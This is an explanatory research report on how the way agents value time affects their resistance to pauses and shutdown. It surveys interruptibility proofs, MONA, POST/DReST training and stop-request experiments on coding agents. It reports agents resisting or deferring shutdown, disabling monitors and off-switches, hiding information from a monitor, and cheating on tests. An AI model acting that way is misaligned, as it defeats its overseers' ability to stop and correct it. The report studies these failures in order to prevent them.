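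"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that a slightly modified version of this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense: its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero. The probability of interruption can rise with time t as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The paper offers this result as a counterexample to the claim, made by Omohundro among others, that a highly intelligent agent will resist being shut down. It is a fair counterexample if the claim is that all such agents must resist. But it is little evidence of how many would, since this agent is designed to ignore interruptions.

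The discount factor enters the proof through the effective horizon H(ε), the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth no more than ε:

H(ε) = the smallest k for which γᵏ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε

Suppose the agent's model of the world is wrong, and the error reduces the value it obtains by more than ε. The agent could then discover the error within H(ε/2) steps by following either the policy that is best in the true world or the one that is best in the wrong model. So it needs uninterrupted stretches of exploration at least that long, in which its random actions happen to match one of these policies. The stretches keep growing, so for any γ below 1 they eventually become long enough.

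"Eventually" can mean a very long time. For a mistake with a loss of 0.02, the table shows the horizon and the age at which the stretches first reach that horizon (own illustration).

| Discount factor | Effective horizon H(0.01) | Age at which exploration lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 steps | About 3,000 steps |
| 0.9 | 66 steps | About 5 × 10²⁸ steps |
| 0.99 | 917 steps | About 10³⁹⁸ steps |

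Patience doesn't change the result in the limit, but it postpones the point at which the proof promises anything beyond any practical timescale.

### Before the limit

The results for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also concern the limit of endless training. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a condition that applies to every update. The chance of interruption must not affect what the agent learns from a step, given its current estimates, the state and the action taken. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. Q-learning meets both requirements if it explores enough, but ordinary Sarsa fails the first because its update target depends on the next action.

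El Mhamdi and colleagues are mainly concerned with groups of learners. For example, two self-driving cars on a narrow road are trained to go fast without getting too close to each other. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he is in effect being trained not to use them. Bob's car learned this from interruptions of Adam's car, so making each car safe on its own isn't enough. The researchers show that the problem goes away if every agent gets a signal when any agent has been interrupted and leaves those steps out of its training.

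Even under their condition, interruptions affect which states the agent visits most. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, this only changes how quickly each estimate improves. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it may fit the states that interruptions lead to at the expense of others. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave this case open and suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

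An agent that doesn't try to avoid interruptions may still handle them badly. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose controller keeps a running memory of nearby traffic, which it can only partly observe. When a pilot or safety system temporarily takes over, the memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres the controller didn't choose, and the drone collides more often after the controller regains control. A redesigned memory that takes account of interruptions reduced these collisions by 74% without harming uninterrupted flights. The theory of safe interruptibility assumes that an agent can resume its old policy after an interruption, but designers have to build that ability into an agent with a memory.

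### What the training record contains

In the two-state example, the interruption forces the agent to take a bad action. A pause that only delays the agent's work can appear in the training data in at least three ways, and the agent learns something different from each.

Suppose an agent can reach a reward through a corridor where, half the time, its overseer pauses it for ten steps. It can also take a detour that is two steps longer but has no pauses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking the detour makes the reward worth 0.9² = 81% of its value after an unpaused trip through the corridor. If the pause counts as ten steps of delay, taking the corridor makes the reward worth only 67% of that value on average.

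If the training record has no step for the pause, it goes straight from the last moment before the pause to the first moment after it, so the time spent paused adds no discounting. If the world also stood still, the record contains no trace of the pause, and every algorithm learns to take the corridor, even one that simply maximises the recorded reward. The agent can still learn to avoid a pause that makes it forfeit reward, because it receives less reward afterwards.

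When a pause adds ten steps with zero reward, the result depends on the algorithm and on how those steps are recorded. If the record shows the agent choosing to wait in the corridor, Q-learning values the corridor as if the agent will never wait there, because waiting is a poor choice, so the agent takes the corridor. Sarsa includes the waiting in its estimates, so its agent takes the detour. If the record instead shows the agent in a special "paused" state, where its actions have no effect, the delay becomes part of the environment and the Q-learning agent takes the detour too.

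When a pause is recorded as **one long step**, some algorithms discount what follows it by γᵈ, where d is the extra delay, much as the lift program discounts for every clock tick. These are called semi-Markov models, and they suit hierarchical agents, which may treat a whole behaviour, such as walking to the stairs, as one decision. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys such agents. Because the pause's length is recorded correctly, any algorithm that learns the right values from the record will take the detour if γ is above about 0.72.

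| Record of the pause | Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | Sarsa, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No step | Corridor | Corridor |
| Ten steps of chosen waiting | Corridor | Detour |
| Ten steps in a paused state | Detour | Detour |
| One long step | Detour | Detour |

The most accurate record is therefore among the worst for an overseer who wants the agent to accept pauses. Langlois and Everitt note more generally that a designer can often choose whether an intervention counts as a change to the agent's action or a change to the world, and that Q-learning ignores only changes to the action.

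Deleting the whole episode in which a pause happened, rather than leaving out only the pause, can distort what the agent learns. In *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an agent chooses between an action worth γ/2 and one worth γ/3. The second action sometimes leads to a good outcome and sometimes to a worse one, and the overseer interrupts whenever the worse one comes up. If the overseer deletes the interrupted episodes, only the good outcomes remain, and the second action seems to be worth 2γ/3. The agent then prefers that action and is interrupted more often than before.

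El Mhamdi and colleagues can safely drop interrupted steps because, in their model, the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the action, not on the action's outcome. This condition doesn't hold when overseers stop an agent because they see a result going wrong.

### Pauses on a schedule

Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of scheduled stops, where a robot is stopped for an hour every night at 2 a.m. or told in advance about a particular stop. They would want the robot to accept the stop and also to prepare for it, for example by not starting a delicate job at 1:55 a.m. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

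An agent prepares for a stop only if it expects to lose something by it, and the same expected loss gives it a reason to resist. A learner that ignores interruptions will start the delicate job every night, even if a stop will spoil it. As an invented example, suppose a learner that foresees interruptions would lose 20 units of reward if a stop spoiled its work. It could avoid this by giving up 2 units to tidy up first, or 5 to block the stop. It would tidy up, but if blocking took only 1 unit, it would block the stop instead. An overseer who wants such an agent to prepare has to make sure that the agent gives up less reward by preparing than by resisting, whatever work it is doing.

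### Ignoring changes to the reward function

A pause, as defined here, does not change the agent's goals, but overseers may also want to stop an agent to correct its goals. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) treats the two as parallel problems, where interruptibility is safe change of policy and corrigibility is safe change of values.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the idea behind safe interruptibility to agents whose reward function a user may change. These agents judge every possible future by their current reward function. If a user later changes that function, the agent's later actions will serve a different goal, so its plans are time-inconsistent. One kind of agent predicts that its later self will work towards something else, and so has a reason to prevent the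 change. The other kind plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep its current reward function.

One example is a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also alter its own reward function on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does |
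|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Alters its reward function to pay for both, and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and considers changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores changes | Walks past the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds |

The discount factor γ affects resistance to correction only if the agent considers future changes to its reward function. Suppose such an agent's current reward function gives 1 per step for collecting rocks and nothing for what it would do once corrected. If the correction would take effect at the next step and last forever, the agent would give up as much as γ/(1 − γ) in reward to avoid it, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99 (own illustration). An agent that ignores such changes would give up nothing at any γ. Everitt and colleagues suggest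 that Q-learning may naturally ignore these changes and that some variants of Sarsa may naturally consider them.

The ignoring agent is naive about its later selves, in the sense used for hyperbolic discounters. Naive hyperbolic discounters caused trouble for overseers because their discounting led them to abandon plans to accept a pause. Here the overseer disrupts the agent's plan, and an agent that fails to predict this is safer because it can't resist the intervention ahead of time.

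Everitt and colleagues list conditions under which this works. The reward function must not affect the world directly, and it must evaluate states of the world rather than later versions of itself. The first condition fails, for instance, if other people can read the agent's reward function, because the agent might then have an incentive to change it to show them that it will cooperate. A drawback is that an agent that does nothing to protect its reward function from the user won't protect it from accidents either.

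Everitt and colleagues describe another design, which does anticipate corrections. The agent treats what the user tells it as evidence about a fixed goal that it doesn't yet know. It has no reason to prevent a correction from a user it trusts, because the correction helps it learn its goal. But its incentive to get that information may be too strong, and they mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

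## Proposals to make agents impatient, short-sighted or neutral about time

A designer could try to change how the agent values time instead of choosing a learning algorithm that ignores interruptions. Most such proposals address shutdown or cheating rather than pauses, and an agent that accepts being shut down may still resist being paused.

### Steep discounting

One idea from online discussions of AI safety is to make an advanced AI too impatient to pursue large, slow schemes. Suppose it discounts exponentially, and a reward loses half its weight with each hour of delay. It would then prefer an immediate reward to one 10³⁰ times as large that takes more than about 100 hours, because 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Exponential discounting is also time-consistent, so the AI has no reason to make itself more patient.

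Suppose this agent receives a reward of 100 every hour (own illustration). It would give up at most about 0.00001 to avoid a permanent shutdown a day from now, but as much as 100 to avoid a one-hour pause that begins just before its next reward. Steep discounting makes the agent ignore a distant shutdown, but gives it a strong incentive to avoid a short pause just before a reward.

The agent stops ignoring the shutdown when it is about to happen, and would then give up as much as 200 to prevent it. Steep discounting mainly helps the overseer by keeping the agent from spending a day preparing to resist. It offers little protection if resisting takes only a minute.

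Growth in rewards can also offset most of the impatience. If the agent's rewards grow by 90% with each hour of work, it values its future as much as an agent with steady rewards and an hourly discount factor of 0.95. It would then give up about 580 to avoid the shutdown a day away, and 1,000 to avoid the one-hour pause. An agent that can quickly gain money, computing power or copies of itself may therefore act patiently even if its designer made it very impatient.

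Impatience also makes an agent less useful, which is the problem behind Thornley's Third Theorem. The agent with a one-hour half-life wouldn't give up 100 now for 190 an hour later. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) see a similar problem with a shutdown timer, which makes an agent prefer to shut down after a set time. They suspect that no setting may be both long enough to keep the agent capable and short enough to be safe. If the timer keeps running during a pause, the pause also uses up some of the agent's fixed lifetime, so the agent still has a reason to resist it.

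### Discounting from a fixed date

Stuart Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* addresses a strange side effect of discounting. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by 10% a year, counting from the date its designers switched it on. After 70 years, rewards have roughly 0.1% of their original weight. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, its best plan from about then on is to look for a way back to the start, when rewards had full weight.

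The agent is time-consistent, since at the start it would already want its later self to do this. The fixed starting date doesn't change an exponential discounter's ordinary choices about the future. The problem arises only because the agent gives the past more weight than the present and thinks it might be able to reach the past.

Armstrong's remedy is to correct the agent's preferences regularly, or even continuously. Each correction replaces the large weights on past dates with much smaller ones, possibly zero. The designer also credits the agent with enough utility to offset any loss from the change, so it has no reason to prevent the correction. Armstrong notes that the agent could still build other agents that later discover time travel and bring resources back to the present. A cap on how much utility the agent can get at any one time would limit this. In the discussion below the proposal,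 he adds that he doesn't think agents should discount at all, but that some designs may need it as a practical tool.

The corrections don't change how the agent weighs one future date against another, so they don't affect its incentive to resist a pause. The compensation is more relevant, because an overseer could also credit an agent for what it loses by being paused. In the Tuesday example, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 loses 3 on Tuesday when its reward of 30 moves to Wednesday. A credit of 3 on Tuesday makes it indifferent to the pause. It is also indifferent on Monday, when the loss and the credit are each worth 2.7 (own illustration).

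An overseer can't choose a single credit that makes a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 indifferent to the pause on both Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday, the delay reduces the value of the agent's reward from 30 to 15, so it needs a credit of 15 to be indifferent. On Monday, the same delay reduces the reward's value by only 5, from 15 to 10, while Tuesday's credit is worth 7.5. If the agent expects the credit, it would give up as much as 2.5 on Monday to make sure the pause happens.

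Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent fully compensated for shutdown acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep its off-switch working.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine extreme impatience with advice from an overseer. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

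Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA considers only the reward for the current step, which is the same as setting γ = 0, but it adds a second term to that reward:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

In MONA, the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. An agent with a low γ and no approval term gets little credit for useful preparation. A MONA agent can learn to prepare if the overseer recognises the preparation as useful, because it gets the credit immediately, whatever happens later.

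Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence the later ones too. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

They tested the method in three environments:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad code look good. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
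- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
- An agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, but the MONA agent pushed in one.

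In MONA, the approval must not depend on what happens later. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the loan model finish the task, the model being trained learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

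None of these tests involved a pause, but the theorem implies that training gives the agent no reason to avoid a pause or shutdown that comes after the current step, because the stop can't reduce the reward for that step. This holds however long the stop lasts, unless the overseer approves of avoiding it.

An agent with γ = 0 and no approval term can still resist a pause that affects the current step. On Tuesday, it gets an immediate reward of 16 if it resists and nothing if it accepts, so it resists. If the overseer gives an approval of 30 for accepting the pause, because good work will follow on Wednesday, a MONA agent accepts (own illustration). Any approval above 16 is enough, provided the overseer gives none for resisting. But an overseer who cares about speed and approves of avoiding interruptions would train the agent to avoid them. With MONA, whether the agent resists pauses depends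 on the overseer's judgement rather than on a discount factor.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) aims to remove an agent's preferences about when it shuts down, without changing how patient it is. It proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips in two steps to making four in two steps, but it has no preference between either of these and making a thousand in ten steps.

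Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Improving one of the options doesn't end this lack of preference, as it would end ordinary indifference. The agent still chooses at random between the ten-step life and a two-step one, however many paperclips the ten-step life contains. Thornley's Third Theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that an agent can compare any two options.

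An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless to an overseer. Thornley answers that a capable agent is never certain when it will shut down. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, it has some chance of running for any given length of time, so it is choosing between lotteries over the same lengths.

He then compares the agent to a customer whose free ice cream depends on the spin of a wheel. If the customer has no preference between the flavours, they won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make some lengths more likely. Thornley calls this neutrality, and his example is an agent that wants paperclips:

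| | If it shuts down after one step | If it shuts down after two steps | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip for both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

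With some further assumptions, the agent adds up its utility for each possible length of its life and ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length. It acts like a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying. Such a person would still save for the future. Suppose an agent can earn $1 for its user now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Its life is either short, ending before the next step, or long. Taking the $1 gives 1 in the short life and 1 in the long one, for a sum of 2. Waiting gives 0 and 3, for a sum of 3, so the agent waits. Unlike steep discounting, neutrality doesn't stop an agent from making long-term investments.

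Neutrality can make an agent reckless, though. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%. A neutral agent steals, because stealing gets it one more dollar whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown, so the overseer can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

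### Training agents to be neutral

To train an agent in this way, Thornley and colleagues use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times without being able to remember its earlier attempts, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. On attempt i, collecting a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. This discounting does not depend on delay, though a separate factor γ can still make the agent prefer coins sooner.

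Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the longer one on its first attempt (own illustration). On the second attempt, choosing the longer one again multiplies its reward by 0.95, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by 1.05. If it always chose the longer one, the multiplier would fall to about 0.2 by the 32nd attempt. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is therefore to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this.

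They first tested DReST in nine small gridworlds with simple agents that learned each grid separately. In one grid, the agent had four steps to collect coins, or eight if it pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to press the button about half the time and to collect the best coin they could reach in the steps they had. These agents needed few extra attempts compared with agents trained on an ordinary reward.

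Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the method to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 grids they hadn't seen. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the length it chose. They scored neutrality by how evenly the agent chose between lengths, with a maximum score of 1 when there were two lengths.

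| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Agent trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are standard methods for training a policy directly, and an agent trained with A2C learned to disable its off-switch in the experiment by Leike and colleagues. In the new grids, the DReST agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from relying too heavily on the details of the training grids. A neutrality of 0.75 is still some way from an even choice, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would get about that score.

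An agent that chooses at random between lengths may still give something up to avoid shutdown. The team tested for this in a later version of the experiments, with the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question offered an option that made a longer run more likely but lowered the score for every length. A fully neutral model would never choose it. DReST training reduced the average probability of choosing it from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became less likely to choose options that influenced shutdown when they would have raised its score for every length, so it may have learned to avoid such options in general rather than to be neutral.

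### Whether a neutral agent accepts a pause

POST removes preferences between trajectories of different lengths, but a pause doesn't necessarily change a trajectory's length. Suppose the agent in the Tuesday example will shut down on Friday whether or not its overseer pauses it on Tuesday. If length is measured in calendar days, both trajectories are equally long, so the agent can prefer one to the other. It then makes the same choice as any other agent with its discount function, accepting the pause if γ = 0.9 and resisting it if γ = 0.5.

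Thornley intends something close to this, because a robot with no preference about being put out of action might walk into traffic. He suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot hit by a car stops working but hasn't received the signal, so its trajectory continues. In his example, the signal comes at step 5 whatever the robot does. If the robot crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of the four steps before the signal and a 50% chance of earning nothing, so its expected total is 2. If it waits one step for the road to clear, it earns 3. A neutral robot therefore waits, giving up some reward to avoid being put out of action.

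The same numbers can be applied to a pause (own illustration). Suppose an overseer stops the robot for steps 2 and 3 by cutting its power, without sending the signal. If the robot accepts the pause, its rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, a total of 2. If it spends the first step preventing the pause, they are 0, 1, 1, 1, a total of 3. The neutral robot resists the pause because the total is higher, which is also why it waits for the cars.

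If the overseer pauses the robot by sending the shutdown signal, the robot's trajectory ends there. Resisting would then mean giving up a reward to make a longer trajectory more likely, which a neutral agent won't do. The result therefore depends on how the designer counts a pause:

| How the designer counts the pause | Effect on length | Would a neutral agent give up reward to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
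| Paused steps count, and shutdown comes on a fixed date | None | Yes, if the pause delays or destroys enough reward |
| Paused steps don't count, and shutdown comes on a fixed date | Shorter | No |
| Paused steps don't count, and shutdown comes after a fixed number of working steps | None | Yes, if the pause destroys reward or the agent discounts by the calendar |
| The pause uses the shutdown signal | Ends the trajectory | No |

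If the agent gets no reward for anything after the shutdown signal, it has no reason to save its work or leave the task in a state from which it could resume. This is a disadvantage of using the signal, although it looks like the simplest solution.

A designer could instead apply the idea behind POST directly to pauses, by giving the agent preferences only between trajectories with the same length and the same pattern of pauses. Thornley notes that similar conditions could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them.

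Such an agent would prepare for a pause without resisting it. In the earlier example of a nightly stop, an agent that simply maximised its reward would block the stop, because it loses 1 unit by blocking, 2 by tidying up, and work worth 20 by doing neither. The table shows what the agent loses if it is neutral about pauses and gives both outcomes equal weight (own illustration).

| | Loss if the stop happens | Loss if it doesn't | Sum |
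|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Tidy up | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Block the stop | 21 | 1 | 22 |

The agent ignores the fact that blocking the stop makes it less likely, so it tidies up instead of blocking it. It would then behave as Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to behave when it knows about a scheduled stop.

Nobody has reported training an agent in this way, and the number of contexts could be a problem. A run of ten steps, any of which might be paused, has 1,024 possible patterns of pauses. Grouping them by the total number of paused steps leaves only eleven groups, but the agent could then prefer a pause at a convenient time to an equally long one at a bad time, and might resist the badly timed pause to get the convenient one. Another problem is that the agent wouldn't give up anything to avoid behaviour that leads its overseer to pause it.

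### Unlikely survival

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. A neutral agent doesn't care how its actions affect the probability of being shut down at any given time, so it may plan for a long future that it will almost certainly not have. A commenter on an earlier article by Thornley had a related worry that the agent has to consider absurd situations, such as behaving terribly without anyone shutting it down.

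Thornley's partial answer is that a designer can give each length a different weight, so that the agent acts as if long survival after a shutdown command were unlikely. But the designer has to fix these weights in advance, and they won't change when the agent's own actions make a length more or less likely.

He also describes a case in which such reasoning could make a neutral agent resist shutdown. Suppose surviving after it resisted would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if its life is short and 10 if it is long, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3, so the agent may resist. Thornley expects the resistance to be feeble, because surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist as little as possible. In his example, this minimal resistance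 raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that it could extend its life and collect more coins.

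If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, an agent that always extends the run collects 4, while one that chooses the length at random collects 3 on average. If the long run's coin is worth 100 instead, the figures are 100 and 51 (own illustration). Thorstad is right that the loss can grow without limit. The usefulness scores don't measure this loss, because they compare an agent only with the best result for the length it chose, so the agent that averages 51 gets a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer run.

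Thornley discusses a case much like the tax example, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than your windscreen. But the neutral agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but its user may still want the extra coins.

How much the user loses in practice depends on how often the agent would need to extend its own life to do its job. The agent chooses randomly when it can control exactly how long it runs, as in the grids. Thornley expects it to be uncertain about this in real use. Under that uncertainty, the agent still invests and plans, and the user can leave it running for longer. The user loses more if the agent is also neutral about pauses, because it would then make no effort to avoid interruptions, even those the user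 wants it to prevent.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes another method that sets γ to 0. It first lets the agent refuse shutdown or a change of goals without penalty, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to prevent such requests. The agent's reward for each action is then its own prediction of how well the action would serve its original goal if it refused every request, plus a small bonus for accepting requests. The agent therefore chooses the action that would be best if it were going to refuse, but accepts the requests it receives. The method resembles MONA, but the long-term judgement comes from the agent's prediction instead of a human's approval.

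Hudson tested a version of this on three language models, using only instructions. The models were given programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when Hudson told them to pursue the transformed goal. They still cheated about as often.

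The method has a gap for pauses similar to the one in POST. Hudson's requests change the agent's goal, with shutdown as a special case, but a paused agent keeps its goal. Suppose an agent with an original discount factor of 0.9 expects a reward of 100 in ten steps, and can give up 20 now to prevent a ten-step pause (own illustration). If it can't refuse the pause, it predicts a value of 12.2 for leaving the pause mechanism alone and 14.9 for preventing the pause, so it prevents the pause. If the designer includes pauses among the requests that the agent can refuse, the predicted value of leaving the mechanism alone rises to 34.9. The agent then does so, and accepts the pause for the bonus.

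## Language-model agents told to stop in the middle of a task

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop in which the model proposes a command, a program carries it out, and the model sees the result. Nobody writes a discount function into such an agent, so researchers can only infer one from its choices. For example, they can test whether its willingness to stop changes as it gets closer to finishing a task.

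Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for finishing a 50-step task, and obeying an order to stop for good is worth 30 to it (own illustration). It carries on if the discounted reward exceeds 30. With γ = 0.9, it would disobey only in the last 11 steps, and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would disobey only in the last two. An agent with γ = 0.99, or one that doesn't discount, would disobey at any point in the task. An agent that discounts steeply should therefore start resisting only near the end, while a patient one should resist about equally throughout.

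A rise in disobedience late in the task wouldn't prove that an agent is impatient, though. If an agent that doesn't discount future rewards thinks its chance of earning a reward of 100 is 20% at the start and 90% near the end, its expected reward rises from 20 to 90, so it too would obey early and disobey late.

### Stop requests in recorded tasks

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents). With six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 tests.

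The model could stop, defer the stop or reject it. Before choosing, it could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model deferred the stop, rejected it or went on proposing work. The table shows the percentage of non-compliant responses.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
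|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Most models nearly always stopped. The three task sets used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks alone don't explain the differences between columns. The tests also don't measure how much a model would sacrifice to keep going, because it could ignore the request without losing any reward or making extra effort.

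A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. The main categories, as percentages of those responses, were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

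On SWE-chat, another 18.5% deferred while agreeing to stop, which looks more like misuse of the command than resistance. The stated reasons may also differ from what caused the behaviour.

An agent that believes a stop request is forged has reason to ignore it, however it discounts future rewards. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of cases where a signature check had succeeded and in 28.7% of the others. Qwen chose when to check, so this gap doesn't prove that checking made it comply.

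In further tests where the stop requests had no signature, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Fable 5. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read, which the agents should have ignored. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model's compliance rate can therefore depend on how readily it believes a stop request is real, as well as on its willingness to stop.

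The wish to finish the task is closer to the theory, since an agent that stops permanently loses the reward for unfinished work. In one of the six requests, the model was told that its task had been cancelled and nobody would use its changes. An agent that cares only about completing useful work would lose nothing by stopping in that case. This request had the lowest non-compliance rate on all three task sets, between 0.3% and 1.1%. However, the requests differed in several ways, and without the signature system, a request from a human overseer had a lower non-compliance rate than the cancellation.

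Some models treated a request to stop as a reason to hurry. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This response would make sense for an agent with a fixed lifetime and one valuable result still to obtain, whether or not it discounts future rewards.

### Early and late requests

The next table shows how non-compliance changed with the position of the request. The third row, calculated for this report from the published rates, leaves out responses that called the request suspicious.

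| Percentage of responses | First tenth of the recording | Sixth tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, leaving out suspicion | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench, no signature | 2.3 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, no signature | 14.8 | 16.9 | 22.9 |

Steep discounting predicts the late rise on SWE-bench. Responses that described the work as nearly finished rose from none in the first tenth to 0.24% of all responses in the last. But those that gave no reason rose much more, from 0.05% to 0.77%, so the stated reasons don't explain most of the increase.

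The Terminal-Bench results are harder to reconcile with steep discounting. Non-compliance peaked in the middle of the task and then fell, largely because Qwen's rate dropped from 21.6% to 2.9% as it became less suspicious. The peak remains when the suspicious responses are left out. "Nearly finished" responses also peaked in the middle, at 0.73%, and had almost disappeared by the last tenth of the task, where a steep discounter should be least willing to stop. Perhaps many agents had already done the valuable part of the work by then and would have lost little by stopping.

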